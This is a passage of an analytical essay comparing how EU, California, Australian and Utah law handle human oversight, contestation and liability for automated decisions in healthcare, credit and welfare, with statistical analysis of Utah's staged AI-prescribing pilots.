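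For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of false matches. One reviewer would let 60% through, and two independent reviewers would let 36% through (0.6 × 0.6). The benefit is smaller if both reviewers tend to trust the machine in the same cases.

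These duties don't apply yet. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, and that in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on fixed dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, on 2 August 2028. A German bank that refuses loans based on credit scores must therefore comply with the SCHUFA ruling today, but not with Article 14 until December 2027.

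The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. For private health insurance, it covers programs that assess risk and set prices, but it doesn't clearly cover a program that decides whether to pay for another week of rehabilitation, which is the decision at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit.

Even where Article 14 will apply, it won't ensure that overseers make good use of the abilities it gives them. A hospital could train its doctors, give them a stop button and still assign each of them 400 prescriptions a day. A regulator could argue that the hospital isn't giving overseers the support Article 26 requires, but the Act sets no minimum time per case or target for how many errors they should catch.

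People affected by high-risk systems will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision, and regulators can fine companies that break the rules. The Act does not provide compensation for injuries, so an injured patient would have to rely on negligence law or the new product liability rules.

### Decisions reserved for a professional

California took a more direct approach with its Physicians Make Decisions Act, which came into force in January 2025. Health insurers may use software when reviewing treatment requests, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may make that judgement. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

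An insurer's program may still approve a scan on its own, and New Zealand's accident insurer adopted the same division voluntarily. The software must also consider the individual patient's circumstances and may not rely only on group data, which addresses the worry that a program will treat someone as the average of similar people.

Patients can challenge a denial through the insurer's grievance process and then ask the state for an independent medical review, whose result binds the insurer. The insurer remains responsible, and regulators can penalise it for breaking the rules.

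The statute requires the professional to review the file but sets no minimum time, so a physician with a few seconds per file could approve every denial the program recommends. It also doesn't protect a physician whose employer dislikes it when she overrules the program.

California's statute also would not have protected the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit, because federal rules generally override state law on how Medicare Advantage insurers decide coverage. Federal rules do require a physician or other suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. This rule already existed, which suggests that reserving a decision for a professional is not enough if their employer can still pressure them.

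California would still require a physician to make every refusal even if a program became better than physicians at recognising useless or harmful treatment. I think that drawback is acceptable while insurers profit from denials, but the requirement would be harder to defend for a public service that had nothing to gain from refusing care.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

Australia has gone furthest in openly giving computers the power to decide. Section 6A of its Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the department head use computer programs, under the head's control, to make any decision the head could make under social security law. The Act treats the program's decision as the head's own. Many other Australian statutes have similar clauses.

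If a program cuts off someone's benefit, this legal fiction lets the person appeal as if an official had done it, and the department can't reply that there was no decision to appeal against. The Migration Act 1958 goes a little further by allowing the minister to replace certain decisions with ones that are better for the applicant if the program wasn't working correctly when it made them.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a clause. An Australian tax official typed details into a computer template, which generated a letter to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest on his debt. After he paid, the tax office demanded more interest, explaining that the official had never decided to waive it.

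Two of the three judges in the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. Nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter, so it wasn't a decision and didn't bind the tax office. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, warning that this view doesn't suit a world in which automated systems increasingly produce the outcomes.

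Mr Pintarich lost a lot of money over whether a computer really decides, a question that mattered little to the patient who got the wrong antibiotic. I find Kerr's view more convincing because a citizen can see only the letter, while the tax office is much better placed to check what its templates produce. Under the majority's view, the government can disown a letter more easily the less attention an official gives it.

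Clauses like section 6A avoid that result, but they don't set a standard for how good the program must be. They can't authorise a program to do something the official couldn't lawfully do, so no such clause could have made Robodebt's income averaging lawful. They also don't ensure that anyone understands the program. The department's head is legally the decision maker in millions of cases they will never see.

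The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, provide a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules could have helped a great deal with Robodebt, because a welfare lawyer who read the averaging rule would have quickly seen its flaw.

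The government began consulting on a general framework in November 2024. It has also changed the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. People will be able to learn from these general notices that a program is involved, but not why it refused them.

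### Utah's delegation in stages

Utah suspends specific licensing rules for one company and one task, and reduces human review as evidence comes in, rather than deciding in advance whether a program may prescribe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement with a company lasts up to 12 months at first, the licensing agency must also sign it, and the state can end it at any time.

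The state can waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to prescribe either, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore rely partly on the agency choosing not to act, and it could reconsider.

For Nolla Health's acne treatments, ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

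1. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. The system issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system works from a health questionnaire and photos of the patient's face. It may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. A serious adverse event returns the whole pilot to full human review.

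Doctronic's renewals follow a similar pattern. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to keep reviewing 5% to 10% of renewals each month, even in the last stage. A third pilot, run by Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician agreement rate above 98% for the system's first 250 decisions and above 99% for the next 1,000.

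In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

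In the pilots, every prescription goes out under the licence of a named physician, whom the state's FAQ presents as an accountable practitioner. But Doctronic's contract shields that physician from discipline for merely being the named prescriber, provided she relies on the system and has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, and it keeps her from becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system she barely controlled. But the patient can learn very little from her name on the prescription about who exercised judgement.

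Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry insurance or cover its own losses. The state accepts no liability, according to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*. But Michelle Mello of Stanford argued in a commentary on the pilot that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. A patient could still have to prove in court which standard of care applies to an unlicensed program.

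### What the stages can prove

Suppose Nolla's system gets through its first 100 patients without an error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Statisticians commonly ask how high p could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening. For n cases, the answer comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

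After 100 cases without an error, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. After 500, it is about 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower.

A 3% error rate may be tolerable for acne cream, where a mistake usually means a few weeks of irritated skin, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill. To show that a system makes fatal mistakes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a regulator would need about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake. This supports the state's policy of demanding more evidence when mistakes are more harmful or harder to undo.

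The pilot's standard allows some disagreement. A system that disagreed with the physicians about 5 of the first 100 patients could pass, although its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some of those disagreements will be trivial, and some may be the physicians' mistakes. A target based on agreement can't distinguish a system that is worse than the physicians from one that is better. Meeting the target shows at most that the system behaves much like a doctor, which is poor evidence for the claim that it should decide because it knows more.

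The definition of agreement matters too. Human Progress quotes a summary of Doctronic's first results, in which the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations. Suppose each physician, judging independently, agreed only 83% of the time. The chance that at least one of them agreed would be

1 − 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 97%.

Physicians' opinions overlap, so the true figure for a single physician is probably higher than 83%, but the headline figure doesn't show it. In the other 28% of cases, the system passed the patient to a doctor, and reviewers judged 31% of these referrals too cautious. Erring toward caution is sensible at this stage, though it gives patients less of the convenience that is supposed to justify the pilot.

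The cases also have to resemble later ones. Rosacea is a skin condition that can look like acne but needs different treatment. If 2% of Nolla's future patients have it, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 do (0.98¹⁰⁰). Even if two of the first 100 have it, the system could get both wrong and still meet the 95% target. Stage one can also finish in four weeks, but acne creams often take two or three months to work, so the physicians will have approved many of the treatment plans before anyone can tell whether they worked.

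Utah has already tightened one of its rules to address part of this problem. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 patients in total. If their drugs had been spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have had 25 cases, and 25 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as about 11%. The revised rule requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, which lowers the limit to about 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

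Changes to the system can undermine the evidence. Doctronic promises in its proposal to update its AI regularly and to use feedback from clinical outcomes in its training. If an update changes how the system judges kidney disease, the record from the first stage partly describes a version no longer in use. The company could rerun old cases on the new version, as MYCIN's builders did after changing a rule, but a regulator would have to require it.

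Repeated testing can also mislead. A system with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of handling 100 cases without an error. If a company could retest the same system until a batch of 100 had no errors, it would have about a 39% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Regulators therefore need to count the failed batches too.

Monthly sampling can miss rare faults for months. Suppose the acne system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same serious mistake in five of them. A 10% sample has about a 59% chance of missing all five (0.9⁵). After three months, 15 patients have received the wrong treatment, and the chance that reviewers have seen none of these cases is still about 21%. Reviewing every side effect helps if patients report them. Reviewers would probably find the fault sooner with a sample weighted towards unusual patients than with a random one.

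Evidence of benefit takes longer still. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious harm. It also had no robust evidence that patients were better off, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

Even with these limits, I think staged delegation is better than deciding everything at the start. If a regulator required proof of a 0.6% error rate before any patient used a system, the company might have no way to get the evidence. With staged delegation, physicians can catch many of the early mistakes while the evidence accumulates. This works only if the state is willing to stop or reverse the delegation, and doing so becomes harder once patients rely on the service.

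### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What a person must do | How the affected person can contest it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Review an automated decision on request, in most cases where the law allows one | Put their side, get a human review and challenge the result | The organisation that controls the data, which can include the maker of a score |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversee a high-risk system, with the ability to override or stop it | Ask for an explanation and complain to a regulator | Makers and users face fines; compensation depends on other laws |
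| California's insurance law | Make every denial based on medical necessity | Use the insurer's grievance process, then independent medical review | The insurer |
| Australian statutes | Nothing in each case; the law treats an official as the decision maker | Appeal as if an official had decided | The government |
| Utah's pilots | Approve each prescription, then review afterwards, then check samples | Ask for a physician, complain to the state or sue | The company, and possibly the named physician; the state excludes itself |

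None of these approaches does much about who controls a system's priorities. If a vendor lowered its threshold for a preventive heart drug, a European patient might get an explanation of her own recommendation, and a Californian insurer would still need a professional to refuse a patient the drug. Neither patient would have a say in the threshold. Utah comes closest, because the state must approve a pilot's benchmarks and publishes its agreements, but patients have no vote on either.

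The loss of skill gets even less attention. The AI Act requires competent overseers and California requires competent reviewers, but neither law requires employers to give them enough unaided practice to stay competent. The last stage of Utah's pilots will depend on physicians who can recognise a bad acne prescription. If the pilots succeed, fewer physicians will write acne prescriptions themselves, and the state's agreements don't require anyone to keep them in practice.
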